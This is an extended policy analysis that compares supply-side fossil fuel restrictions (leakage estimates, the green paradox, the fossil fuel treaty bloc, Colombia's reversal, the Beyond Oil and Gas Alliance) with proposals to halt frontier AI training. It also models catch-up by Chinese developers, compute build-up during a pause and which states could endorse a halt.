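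If training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will go from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP in about three years, so two people who disagree a hundredfold about how much compute is dangerous disagree by only about three years about when the danger arrives. This assumes that companies can keep paying for such growth, which is far from certain. Still, an AI campaign would probably do better to publish how many years remain before the largest run reaches each of several possible limits, rather than a single percentage. It should also show the source of every estimate, as the fossil fuel registry does, because the companies will know the real figures and can embarrass a campaign that has guessed badly.

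## Whether a halt in one place moves production elsewhere or speeds it up

When one government drops its drilling plans, world production falls by less than the cancelled amount, because other producers sell more to the customers left behind. The share of the cut that they replace is called leakage. If leakage is close to 100%, a partial halt achieves almost nothing, and some defenders of American drilling have argued that it is. A halt may also backfire if companies that expect a limit hurry to produce before it takes effect. Advocates of limits on frontier AI scaling face both objections when people ask what China would do.

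### How to calculate leakage

If a state takes one barrel of oil a day off the world market, buyers compete for what is left and the price rises. At the higher price, some wells elsewhere become worth drilling, and some consumers drive less or buy an electric car. The price settles when extra production and reduced consumption together cover the missing barrel.

How they divide it depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, *s*, is the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price goes up by 1%. The demand elasticity, *d*, is the percentage by which consumers cut back. If the market sells *Q* barrels a day and the price rises by a proportion *p*, then

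*s p Q* + *d p Q* = 1,

so *p Q* = 1/(*s* + *d*). World consumption therefore falls by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a barrel, and leakage is *s*/(*s* + *d*).

With *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3, consumption falls by 0.375 barrels for each barrel withdrawn, and leakage is 62.5%. If a country withdrew a million barrels a day from a market of 100 million, the price would rise by about 1.25%, other producers would add 625,000 barrels a day, and consumers would use 375,000 fewer. Leakage reaches 100% only if consumers buy the same amount at any price or other producers can supply unlimited oil at today's price, and neither is plausible.

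The formula doesn't depend on the size of the country, so a barrel withheld by a small producer reduces total output by as much as one withheld by a large producer. But if a group of producers freezes its output together, only outsiders can respond to the higher price. If the group accounts for a share *c* of the supply that would have responded, leakage falls to (1 − *c*)*s* / ((1 − *c*)*s* + *d*). With half of that supply in the group, leakage in the example falls from 62.5% to 45%.

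### Published estimates for oil

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, collected published elasticities. The 21 demand estimates they kept average 0.33 and the nine supply estimates average 0.42, which gives a leakage of 56%. Oil from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kg of greenhouse gases per barrel from extraction to combustion, against an average of 520 kg, so leaving a barrel of it in the ground avoids about 350 kg after leakage. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of the study's 1.53 million simulations, which used different elasticities and sources of oil.

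In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) modelled the oil, coal and gas markets to estimate the effect of Norway extracting less oil. In their model, extra oil production elsewhere offsets about 55% of Norway's cut. Some consumers also switch to coal or gas as oil becomes more expensive, which cancels roughly another 9% of the emissions saving. After small corrections for the energy used in extraction, each tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway kept in the ground as oil would reduce world emissions by 0.35 tonnes. This result depends heavily on what OPEC does.

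| Assumption about the oil market | Net cut in world emissions per tonne kept in the ground |
|---|---|
| OPEC maximises its yearly income (main case) | 0.35 |
| OPEC competes like any other producer | 0.38 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 |
| OPEC keeps the price fixed | 0.005 |
| Supply twice as elastic as demand | 0.20 |
| Demand twice as elastic as supply | 0.53 |

Fæhn and colleagues calculated that Norway could meet a given target for world emissions most cheaply by making about two-thirds of the cut through lower oil extraction. Relying on lower consumption at home would more than double the cost. The case for cutting production is fairly strong because Norway produces about 2% of the world's oil and uses less than 0.3%, unless OPEC defends a fixed price, in which case it would replace every barrel that Norway gave up.

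Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus found that if the United States ended new leases on federal land, each barrel of federal oil left undeveloped would reduce world consumption by half a barrel, as The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported. Their institute, the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), summarised an earlier version of the study, in which the effect ranged from 4 million to 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030. The low figure is for a scenario in which other countries do little about climate change, and the high one is for a scenario with shrinking fossil fuel supplies and plenty of cheap renewable energy. Cheap alternatives make it easier for consumers to give up oil when the price rises, which raises *d*.

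*Quantifying supply-side climate policies* examines how companies responded to 84 reforms of production taxes between 2000 and 2019, and finds that higher taxes mainly reduced exploration and discoveries. It then simulates a surcharge of 20 percentage points on oil royalties, and estimates that if only the wealthy countries of the OECD adopted it, producers elsewhere would offset 47 to 73% of the reduction in emissions.

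The studies mostly put leakage between a half and three-quarters. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can identify the well in Texas that replaced one in Norway. Even at the high end, a partial halt would still cut world production by about a quarter of the amount halted. A country can also avoid leakage by cutting its own consumption by as many barrels as its production. Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* explains that the world price then stays the same, so other countries have no reason to produce or burn more.

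### Buying the deposits that others would open

Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, proposed that a coalition of countries should buy foreign fossil fuel deposits and leave them in the ground. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel and the coalition's own cuts would push the price to $73. The most important deposits to buy are those that cost between $70 and $73 a barrel to extract. They are worth nothing to their owners at today's price and would be worth at most $3 a barrel after the rise, so the coalition could buy them cheaply. Kellogg Insight describes these marginal deposits as the coalition's first purchases. With them off the market, the higher price brings no extra production, so *s* is effectively zero over that range and leakage disappears.

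Fæhn and colleagues call this a promising result but expect problems with the contracts. An owner knows much more than the coalition about the cost of exploiting a deposit, so it could exaggerate the deposit's value. Owners could also hold out for more money once they knew the coalition needed their deposit, and a later government might take the deposit back.

The AI equivalent would be to pay the developers just behind the frontier not to catch up. But the number of marginal oil deposits is practically fixed, while anyone with enough money can start an AI company. Payments for not training a model would attract new companies that wanted to be paid. Buying up the chips that outsiders would use would similarly encourage chipmakers to build more factories. Harstad's idea would work better for something that outsiders could not easily reproduce, such as a contract with a key supplier of chipmaking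 machines.

### The green paradox and the rush for licences

The green paradox occurs when an announced future restriction speeds up production today. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn developed the idea as a criticism of demand-side policy, arguing in *Public policies against global warming* (2008) that owners of coal and oil who expect climate policy to tighten will extract their stocks sooner. Suppose an owner can make a profit of $40 a barrel now or $70 in ten years. At 5% interest, the later sale is worth about $43 today, so the owner waits. If the owner expects a growing carbon tax to reduce the future profit to $55, the later sale is worth only about $34 today, so the owner sells now.

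The evidence is mixed. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* studied the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill of 2009 and 2010. Oil futures fell on days when the bill's odds of passing rose in a prediction market, and the paper estimates that passage would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4%. But Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019, because companies expected less demand later.

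Both findings may be right. The owner of a finished well can pump faster if they expect prices to fall, but a company deciding whether to open a new field needs years of future sales to recover its investment. Fæhn and colleagues cite research by Anthony Venables in which lower expected prices speed up production from existing fields and delay the opening of new ones.

If a group of countries credibly announces that it will produce less oil in future, owners elsewhere expect higher prices later and have a reason to save some of their oil to sell then. Hagem and Storrøsten (2019), in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, show that such an announcement delays foreign emissions, which is the reverse of the green paradox.

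Companies inside the country that announces the ban have the opposite incentive, because a licence obtained beforehand is likely to survive it. Joe Biden campaigned in 2020 on ending new oil and gas leasing on federal land. Audubon's *Despite a Pledge to Ban It, Oil and Gas Permitting Is Up* describes a "mad rush to lock in drilling rights" around his election. He paused leasing a week after taking office, but the pause did not apply to the more than 38 million acres companies already held. E&E News' *Biden paused leasing. Oil boomed anyway* reports that many drillers had secured rights before the inauguration, and that 90% of New Mexico's federal leases could have kept operating under a long-term freeze.

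Companies would have filed some of these applications anyway. Devon Energy, which secured more than 500 permits in 2020, told The Colorado Sun (2021) that it had planned them for years. Demand for energy was also recovering from the pandemic, so it is hard to tell how many applications companies filed because they feared a ban.

A rush for permits also does less damage than a rush to pump oil. The extra permits mostly delayed when a ban would start to reduce production. A study reported by S&P Global (2021) found that companies in the Rocky Mountain states had stockpiled enough leases and permits to go on drilling as before. Biden acted quickly once in office, but the companies had been on notice throughout the election campaign.

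### A training halt in one country

If the United States stopped all training above a compute threshold and other countries carried on, customers who wanted stronger models would eventually buy them abroad, and their money would pay for foreign training runs. Some researchers would leave for companies that could still use their skills, and American developers might rent chips in other countries. But the halt would also free American chips to run existing models, which would make those models cheaper and hold down foreign developers' income, at least until the foreign models were clearly better.

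The oil formula adds up barrels, but the most capable model anywhere matters more for AI than the total amount of training. It is therefore easier to measure leakage in time. Let *L* be the number of years by which followers lag behind the frontier, and let *r* be their speed after the halt as a fraction of the frontier's earlier speed. They need *L*/*r* years to reach the model at which the leaders stopped. After *T* years they have made *rT* years' worth of progress, of which *L* years' worth went on catching up. The share of the halted progress that has reappeared elsewhere is then

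leakage = *r* − *L*/*T*,

or zero if the followers have not yet caught up.

Chinese models are fairly close behind the best American ones. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, at 58, while Xiaomi claimed about 46 for its new open model. Index scores do not convert directly into months, so the table uses the seven-month average.

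| Years since the halt | Leakage if followers match the frontier's old speed (*r* = 1) | Leakage at *r* = 0.6 | Leakage at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 81% | 41% | 11% |
| 5 | 88% | 48% | 18% |

At full speed, the followers would overtake the halted frontier after seven months, and by the third year leakage would be higher than in nearly all the oil studies. At 0.6 of that speed, they would need about a year to catch up. In the long run, the speed *r* matters more than the lag, because a fixed lag has less effect each year.

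Followers might well slow down if the leaders stopped, because they learn from the leaders' published research, sometimes train their models on answers from the leaders' models, and have limited access to the best chips under American export controls. But *r* could also rise if the halt sent them customers, experienced staff and chips that American companies no longer needed. A government that halted training but let companies sell their idle chips abroad would help its competitors catch up, so a halt would work much better if the chips stayed at home.

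A halt would also leak through downloads, because ordinary use would stay legal and an American company could run a stronger Chinese open model on its own servers. The government could forbid this, much as a country can avoid oil leakage by cutting its consumption along with its production, but then the campaign would be limiting use after all.

### A halt on chip production

A halt on making AI chips would probably leak less at first, because a new factory takes years to build and outsiders could not respond quickly to higher prices. If the countries in an agreement made 90% of the world's new AI computing power and stopped, outsiders who doubled their output would replace about 11% of the lost production.

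Chip production outside the agreement would rise later, because a shortage makes new factories worth building. Outside governments might also fund unprofitable factories to avoid depending on others. The agreement would then have to restrict the sale of chipmaking machines, as MIRI's draft does.

A halt in chip production would not affect the chips already in data centres, so frontier scaling could continue on them for a while. It would also hurt ordinary users more than a training halt would, because running any model would become more expensive as old chips failed.

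### Racing before a cap

MIRI's draft treaty would protect existing models, so a large training run just before the deadline would be as attractive as a drilling permit just before a ban. The training run would probably be more dangerous, because a finished model can be used and copied at once, while a company with a permit still has to drill. With three months' notice, OpenAI could use its planned site in Texas for a run about 2,200 times larger than MIRI's cap and keep the resulting model.

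Developers would have long notice of a treaty, since governments would negotiate for a year or more and then ratify the text. They might use that time to stockpile chips. Tencent told investors in November 2023, a few weeks after Washington tightened its export rules, that it already had enough Nvidia chips for at least a couple more generations of its model. Chips lose their value faster than oil in the ground, since newer ones soon do more work for the same money, but a few years' supply could still be useful.

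Negotiators could remove much of the incentive to race by choosing a cut-off date in the past. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, measured most countries' cuts in CFCs against their 1986 levels, so those countries could not gain by increasing production during the talks. An AI treaty could protect only models finished before negotiations began and require developers to withdraw any larger model finished later. Companies that trained such a model during the talks would risk losing the money they spent on it. The rule would be hard to enforce once somebody had published or stolen a model's weights, and governments would come under pressure to exempt a model that millions of people already used.

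Sinn's mechanism applies poorly to AI. An owner who sells a barrel of oil today can't sell it again in ten years, but training a model this year doesn't use up the chance to train another. The evidence on oil investment may be a better guide. Before a cap, developers would use their existing clusters as hard as they could, while investors cancelled data centres that needed several future generations of models to repay them. With a few months' notice, the rush to use existing clusters would outweigh the cancellations, because data centres that were already finished could not be cancelled. With several years' notice, the fall in construction might matter more.

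### Unused computing power

Another objection to a pause is that computing power would build up during the pause and developers would use it all at once afterward. At the growth rates used earlier, the computing power available for the largest run would increase 4.5-fold a year and be about 91 times greater after a three-year pause. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the first new run would be equivalent to one with around 2,500 times the computing power of the last run before the pause.

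This is probably an upper limit. Much of the recent growth in training runs comes from higher spending, and investors would spend less if nobody could sell a stronger model. If spending stayed constant, research stopped, and the only gain came from chips doing 1.3 times as much work per dollar each year, the jump would be only about 2.2-fold. The size of the build-up therefore depends mostly on whether a treaty also limits chip production and research, as MIRI's does.

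Even the large jump would only return developers to where they would have been without a pause, so the pause would not make any given model arrive earlier. But developers would lose the intermediate models, whose failures might have warned them about the next ones. Governments could deal with this by raising the cap in steps instead of abolishing it, and by requiring tests at each step. Owners of idle chips would lobby for larger steps.

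The build-up of computing power is more dangerous if somebody breaks the treaty. A government with 91 times as much computing power could secretly finish a training run of a given size much faster than at the start, which would leave inspectors less time to notice and other governments less time to react.

### Where the oil comparison fails

A country that leaves its oil in the ground removes a competitor and makes other producers' oil more valuable, without depriving them of anything. A halt by the leading AI developers could instead slow the followers, because AI developers soon adopt each other's methods and the followers would have less to copy. A country might therefore reduce progress abroad as well as at home. An early halt is worth more than a late one, because a late halt can't take back what a company has published or what its former employees remember.

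The gains to rivals also differ between oil and AI. Saudi Arabia earns more money if Norway stops drilling, whereas if the United States stops training, a Chinese developer might gain customers and the Chinese government might gain better cyberweapons and intelligence. A government that wants those advantages will not wait for prices to rise. It might speed up because the leader's halt gives it a chance to win, or slow down because the leader seems less threatening. The oil studies don't show which response is more likely.

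If half of the fossil fuel production halted in one place moves elsewhere, the halt still does half as much for the climate as one with no leakage, because each barrel left unburnt reduces warming a little. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a leaky halt on AI development only delays the danger. A delay of a year or two could still be very valuable if researchers used it to make such systems safer, or if governments used it to reach an agreement that included the followers.

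The leader could limit its risk by promising to resume training if a follower came within, say, three months of its best model. If followers started seven months behind and advanced at full speed, the leader would resume after only four months. At 30% of that speed, the halt would last a little over a year. But the condition would weaken the stigma a campaign was trying to create, since the leader would be telling everyone that frontier scaling is acceptable when a rival is close behind.

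## Endorsement by states that produce little and restraint by states that produce much

Most governments in the treaty bloc have almost no fossil fuel production to cut, so they have little that could leak to other producers. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative counts this in their favour, and in its statement from Antalya it praised "the countries that did the least to cause the crisis" for taking the lead. These countries probably do have the best grounds for complaint, but their opposition to drilling does not show whether the idea could survive in a country that depends on oil revenue.

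### When an endorsement costs nothing

An endorsement is costless if the government would act in the same way without it. Its expected cost is roughly

*C* = *D* + *pV*.

*D* is the government's immediate loss, such as cancelled licences or an offended trading partner. *V* is the value of the deposits it would have to leave in the ground, and *p* is the probability that a treaty will ever make it do so.

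For Nauru and most other island members, *V* is zero because they have no fossil fuels to extract. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of what a producer would do. That doesn't make these members insincere, since Tuvalu, for example, may lose most of its land to the sea.

A producer can also join at little expected cost while *p* is small. If a government has an undeveloped gas field worth $10 billion and sees a 2% chance that the treaty will stop it from using the field, the expected cost is $200 million, which the hope of debt relief might easily outweigh. If negotiations go well and the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost becomes $5 billion. Members with something to lose are therefore likely to hesitate as the treaty becomes more likely to bind them, and they may ask for exemptions instead of leaving. Newell similarly expects that the large producers might eventually join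 and push for a weak text.

### The bloc's share of world production

Four members account for nearly all of the bloc's known fossil fuel production. The table gives rough shares of world output in 2024.

| Member | Oil | Gas | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Pakistan | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Ghana | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Timor-Leste | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0 |
| All four | about 1% | about 1% | about 0.8% |
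| Without Colombia | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The bloc produces about 1% of the world's fossil fuels. This figure leaves out six governments that joined earlier in 2026, though a large producer's joining would probably have been widely reported.

If all the members stopped producing oil, they would take about a million barrels a day off the market. Prest and colleagues' elasticities imply leakage of 56%, so world consumption would fall by about 430,000 barrels a day, roughly half of the growth in oil demand in 2024.

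### Timor-Leste, Pakistan and Ghana

When Timor-Leste joined in September 2023, petroleum provided the vast majority of its export revenue, according to Truthout's *Island Nations Back Fossil Fuel Treaty at Global Citizen Festival* (2023). Its old offshore field was nearly exhausted, but its government still wants to develop Greater Sunrise, a large gas field between Timor-Leste and Australia. Petroleum savings pay for most public spending and could run out in the 2030s. Few governments have a larger *V* relative to their economy.

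Pakistan endorsed the proposed treaty in December 2024. In October 2025 it accepted bids for more than twenty offshore exploration blocks, in its first such auction for nearly two decades. The auction makes sense for a country that imports much of its fuel and wants to import less, but the treaty's first pillar would forbid it. The endorsement may have hurt Pakistan slightly in other ways, because the country depends on Saudi loans and Gulf oil.

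Ghana's oil output has fallen by about a third since its 2019 peak. In 2025 its government signed a memorandum to extend the licences for its main offshore fields to 2040, in return for up to 20 more wells and about $2 billion of investment. Ghana joined the bloc in 2026.

These governments can reply that richer producers should go first. That is a fair argument about phasing out existing fields, but a weaker defence of opening new ones, because the campaign wants expansion to end everywhere. Joining the bloc doesn't involve making a promise, so these governments haven't broken one.

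Guatemala comes closest to restraint among the new members. In August 2025 its government let the contract for its main oilfield expire, largely because the field lies in a national park. But the field was small, and the government made the decision before joining the bloc, so the treaty campaign deserves little credit.

### Colombia's halt and reversal

Colombia is the only member known to have made a substantial sacrifice to meet the bloc's main demand. Oil and coal bring in about half of its export earnings. Gustavo Petro, a left-wing president who took office in August 2022, stopped awarding new oil and gas exploration contracts, but companies could keep working under existing contracts. At COP28 in December 2023, he announced that Colombia would join the call for a treaty. In April 2026, his government hosted the first Santa Marta conference with the Netherlands.

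Petro's halt was a decision not to sign contracts, and Congress never made it law, so the next president could drop it without legislation. Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026 after promising to strengthen the oil and gas industry and revive exploration. By mid-November Colombia had left the Santa Marta coalition, the Irish government confirmed to reporters. Business Standard's *Fossil fuel transition coalition presses ahead after Colombia's exit* (2026) reports that the Colombian environment ministry and presidential office did not answer questions about the departure.

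The new environment minister, Fabio Arjona, blamed his predecessors' restrictions for gas shortages that had pushed some factories onto dirtier fuels, and argued that more gas would reduce emissions. The halt on new contracts is unlikely to have caused much of the shortage, because gas usually takes years to reach customers after a company signs an exploration contract, and Colombia's older gas fields were already running down. Petro's higher taxes on producers may have had a faster effect by discouraging investment. Even so, people are likely to blame a halt for any shortage that happens during it.

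It is unclear whether Colombia has also left the treaty bloc. The Irish statement concerned only the Santa Marta coalition, and the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative treats the bloc and the Santa Marta process as separate. Head Topics still described Colombia as leading "the initiative" during COP31, but seems to have confused the two. If Colombia is formally still a member, it now joins Pakistan and Ghana in supporting the treaty while looking for more oil. If it has left, the bloc has lost about four-fifths of its oil production.

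Irene Vélez, Petro's former environment minister, told reporters that Santa Marta "has a life of its own". She may be right about the conferences, since Ireland and Tuvalu have taken them over, but the halt on new contracts lasted only from 2022 to 2026. Because of the halt, companies will have fewer discoveries to develop in the 2030s, though the new government can make up part of the loss by auctioning more land.

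A treaty in force would have made the reversal harder, though perhaps not by much, because arms control treaties typically let a member leave after a few months' notice. The main deterrent would have been what Colombia stood to lose by leaving, such as debt relief or buyers for its remaining coal. Petro had accepted the costs of a halt before any of these benefits existed.

### What a supply treaty would need to work directly

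Stankovic, Hovi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating production rather than consumption?* that a supply-side treaty can be directly effective only if all major producers join and stay in, commit to substantial cuts, and keep those commitments, which requires strong enforcement. They see conflict over who gains and who loses as the main obstacle. Fossil fuel industries can lobby, and in some states they also have power because the economy depends on them.

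The three conditions are hard to meet together. Deep cuts and harsh penalties make a treaty less attractive to join, so negotiators can usually attract more producers by asking less of them. The bloc currently meets none of the conditions, and Colombia's exit from Santa Marta shows why the first one includes the word "stay".

The requirement for *all* major producers seems too strict for fossil fuels, given that leakage is well below 100%. Enforcement might also be easier than it looks if the treaty worked alongside limits on consumption. Asheim and Harstad, in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, start from a treaty that restricts only consumption, which lowers the price of fuel and lets a country that defects buy it cheaply. A treaty that restricts only production presumably creates the opposite temptation, because the price rises and a defecting producer can sell at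 a profit. If members restrict both in the right proportion, the price moves less and countries gain less by defecting. Asheim and Harstad conclude that the strongest self-enforcing treaty balances the two.

This is an argument for the Fossil Fuel Treaty to recruit large importers as well as producers. Some were at Santa Marta. Common Dreams' *'Only the Beginning'* reported that nearly half of the countries there produced fossil fuels, but that the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were absent.

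### How far the precedents support norm-building

The campaign relies on stigma. Fossil Fuel Treaty's *Progress* cites the treaties on nuclear weapons, landmines and ozone-depleting chemicals as precedents, but these differ widely in which states joined and what they gave up.

The ozone case fits the three conditions better than it fits norm-building. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it, so the large users were parties from the start.

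The landmine ban is the campaign's best example. Many of the states that signed in 1997 owned mines, and members have since destroyed more than 55 million of them. The number of countries making mines fell from over 50 to about a dozen, and open trade in them nearly stopped. Some states that never signed also changed their behaviour, but it is hard to credit the treaty with all of this. The United States banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. Mines were also fairly easy to give up, because rich armies had other weapons that did much the same job.

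The ban has weakened where keeping it became riskier. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they might need mines on their borders, and all five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. These stable democracies had supported the ban when they felt safe. In the formula, their *V* was low when they joined and later rose sharply.

The members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons resemble the fossil fuel bloc more closely. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, and it entered into force in January 2021. Members promise never to have, make, test or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any, so joining required little change. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any member of NATO. China's arsenal grew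 from about 350 warheads to about 600 between 2021 and 2025. Pakistan, which supports a treaty against fossil fuel expansion, is one of the nine and did not take part in the nuclear negotiations.

More than 70 states now belong to the nuclear weapons ban, so it has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states. But no critical state has joined, and the rapid spread they predict has not followed. The ban's supporters can fairly say that nine years is a short time to discredit weapons that governments have relied on since 1945, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. Still, this one case suggests that another ten or twenty small members would do less for the Fossil Fuel Treaty than a single large producer such as Norway or Canada.

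At COP30, a supporter quoted by the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign acknowledged that not all the big emitters had joined, saying, "What we need is for all the big emitters to work and join us."

### What small states can withhold

States that produce little may still have something producers want, because each can veto an agreement in UN climate talks. During COP31, Panama announced that it would formally object to any agreement that left out fossil fuels, according to allAfrica's *Countries Demand Stronger Climate Deal As Talks in Antalya Reach Final Day*. The threat drew considerable attention to a small country. But a veto can only block an agreement, and oil producers can usually do without one. The talks ended with no main decision, and no producer had to cancel any drilling.

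Three bloc members, Panama, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas, also run three of the world's largest shipping registers. Roughly three-tenths of merchant tonnage sails under their flags, including many oil tankers. Together they could in theory refuse to register tankers that carried oil from new fields. Owners would then move their ships to Liberia or another register, probably within weeks, so the refusal would delay very little oil and the three governments would lose the fees. It might still be worth something, because other governments would have to take a financial sacrifice more seriously than a speech.

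As customers, the thirty governments matter very little. Their economies make up roughly 1% of world GDP.

### Which states could endorse an AI halt at no cost

Almost every government could endorse a halt to frontier AI training without giving up any of its own. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had found, and China about 15%. Other countries hosted the remaining tenth, part of which foreign companies own or rent. States like Vanuatu host almost none.

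The table groups governments by what they would give up and what developers need from them. The grouping is a judgement, and some countries could go in more than one row.

| Governments | Frontier training they would give up | What developers need from them |
|---|---|---|
| Small island states and most poorer countries | None | Their votes, at most |
| India, Brazil and other large emerging economies | Very little so far | Users, and later paying customers |
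| European Union countries, Britain and Canada | A little | Paying customers and researchers |
| The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | A little | Chips, memory and chipmaking machines |
| The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | A growing amount | Electricity, land and investment |
| The United States and China | Nearly all | Permission to operate |

The governments at the top could sign at once, and a campaign modelled on the fossil fuel one would naturally begin with them. But signing would require even less sacrifice from them than from the treaty bloc, which includes some governments with oilfields. A developer whose sales followed world GDP would lose about 1% of its revenue if all the treaty bloc's members stopped buying. The buyers' club described earlier needed at least 23% to hold a developer to its promise.

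States that produce little frontier AI may also have more to lose than their current output suggests. Pakistan announced in 2025 that it would set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres, and Kenya has also sought large data centres. For such a government, pledging to turn away any data centre built for frontier training would mean giving up real investment, so the pledge would be stronger evidence of commitment than a vote for a resolution. The developer could build elsewhere, and most of the planned data centres would probably run existing models anyway, but a few refusals would show that these states were serious about their demand for limits.

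The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do little frontier training but have leverage over the countries that do more. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of the best AI chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the memory that goes into them. A statement of endorsement would cost these governments nothing, but if they refused to supply chips or machines for frontier training, their largest companies would lose some of their most profitable sales. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, but it blocked those sales under American pressure, and an AI campaign would need it to refuse American customers as well.

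This makes AI harder to limit than landmines in one respect. Mid-sized powers such as France and Britain could set an example by giving up their own mines. The mid-sized powers in AI have few frontier models to give up, so they would have to set an example by refusing to supply what others need to build theirs. South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for their defence, and their governments would hesitate to offend Washington to support a treaty that China had not signed.

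The three conditions for direct effectiveness also apply more strictly to AI, because if only the United States or only China halted training, the other could continue. But most frontier training would stop if just those two governments agreed to halt it, whereas oil production is spread over dozens of states. The nuclear ban's first nine years give little reason to think that small states can shame the two into agreeing. Customers and suppliers might have more influence, and they would be worth recruiting before the many governments that would give up nothing by signing.

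## The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance and pledges among producers

Some governments have promised, without waiting for a treaty, to stop licensing oil and gas production. Most of them belong to the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, which Denmark and Costa Rica launched in November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. A government can join the treaty bloc without promising anything about drilling, but the alliance's full members have to stop issuing new licences. This makes the alliance a closer parallel than the bloc to the promises AI developers have made about their own training runs.

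### What the alliance requires

The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance has three grades of membership. The table lists the conditions and members for each grade, taken from the alliance's *Our Members* and *Who We Are* as of November 2025. It leaves out New Zealand, which had left the alliance but was still listed as a member.

| Grade | What a government must do | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Core | End new licensing rounds and set a date, in line with the Paris Agreement, for ending production | Costa Rica, Denmark, France, Greenland, Ireland, Marshall Islands, Portugal, Quebec, Samoa, Spain, Sweden, Tuvalu, Vanuatu, Wales, Washington State |
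| Associate | Take at least one smaller step, such as a partial ban on exploration | California |
| Friend | Support the alliance's declaration and work towards policies on supply | Chile, Colombia, Fiji, Finland, Italy, Kenya, Luxembourg |

The lower grades have few requirements. A government could become an associate by signalling an interest in making commitments before 2025. Oil Change International's *BOGA CSO Expectations Paper* (2022) called for a deadline by which associates would have to meet the full requirements or leave. It also recommended ending the friend grade for governments that control licensing but are not developing policies on it. The alliance has kept both grades.

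Twelve governments joined the alliance at its launch, according to IISD. A year later, AFP's *Alliance to phase out hydrocarbons struggles to attract members* reported that it had no large producers. The alliance had 24 members by COP28 in December 2023, according to Power Technology's *Anti-oil and gas alliance strengthens as COP28 negotiations falter*, and it listed the same number two years later. Several European governments that have stayed out of the treaty bloc, including Denmark, France and Spain, are core members.

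The core members produce roughly 0.1% of the world's oil, most of it Danish. California produces about 0.3% and Colombia 0.8%, but neither has made the core promise. In 2025 California passed a law allowing up to 2,000 new wells a year in Kern County, its main oil region. ZME Science's *New alliance of countries at COP26 wants to leave behind oil* reported that Costa Rica's environment minister, Andrea Meza, admitted at the launch that the signatories were not the main producers.

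### Denmark's decision of December 2020

On 3 December 2020, Denmark's Social Democratic government and five other parties, including three on the right, agreed to cancel the eighth licensing round and all later ones, and to end oil and gas extraction by 2050. Denmark was then the EU's largest oil producer. The Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Denmark introduces cutoff date of 2050 for oil and gas extraction* (2020) called it the largest producer in the world to set a final date. The parties also committed Denmark to leading a global campaign on the role of producing countries, and the alliance presumably grew out of that commitment.

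Oil and gas had brought the Danish state about 541 billion kroner since 1972, but only 5.9 billion in 2019. S&P Global (2020) reported that the climate minister, Dan Jørgensen, expected the decision to cost about 13 billion kroner ($2.1 billion) and to cut production up to 2050 by at least 9 to 15%. Buttler (2020), in *EU's biggest oil producer to end North Sea operations by 2050*, put the affected oil and gas at about 150 million barrels, or a day and a half of world oil consumption.

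With the 56% leakage estimated for oil, world consumption would fall by about 66 million barrels. At 520 kg of greenhouse gases per barrel, Denmark would avoid about 34 million tonnes of emissions, at a cost to the state of roughly $60 a tonne. EU emission permits cost about $36 a tonne at the time, so this was a fairly expensive way to cut emissions. But the total cost was only a little over two years of oil revenue at the 2019 rate.

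The industry's decline made the politics easier. Total, the largest operator, had withdrawn from the eighth licensing round in October, leaving one applicant, according to IENE's *Denmark to end oil and gas hunt in North Sea in 2050*. DKNyt's *Flertal stopper ny oliejagt i Nordsøen i 2050* reported that people took this as a sign that the oil era was already ending. Sikandar Siddique, a member of parliament, pointed out in a question to the climate ministry (Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet) that most existing permits were already due to expire before 2050.

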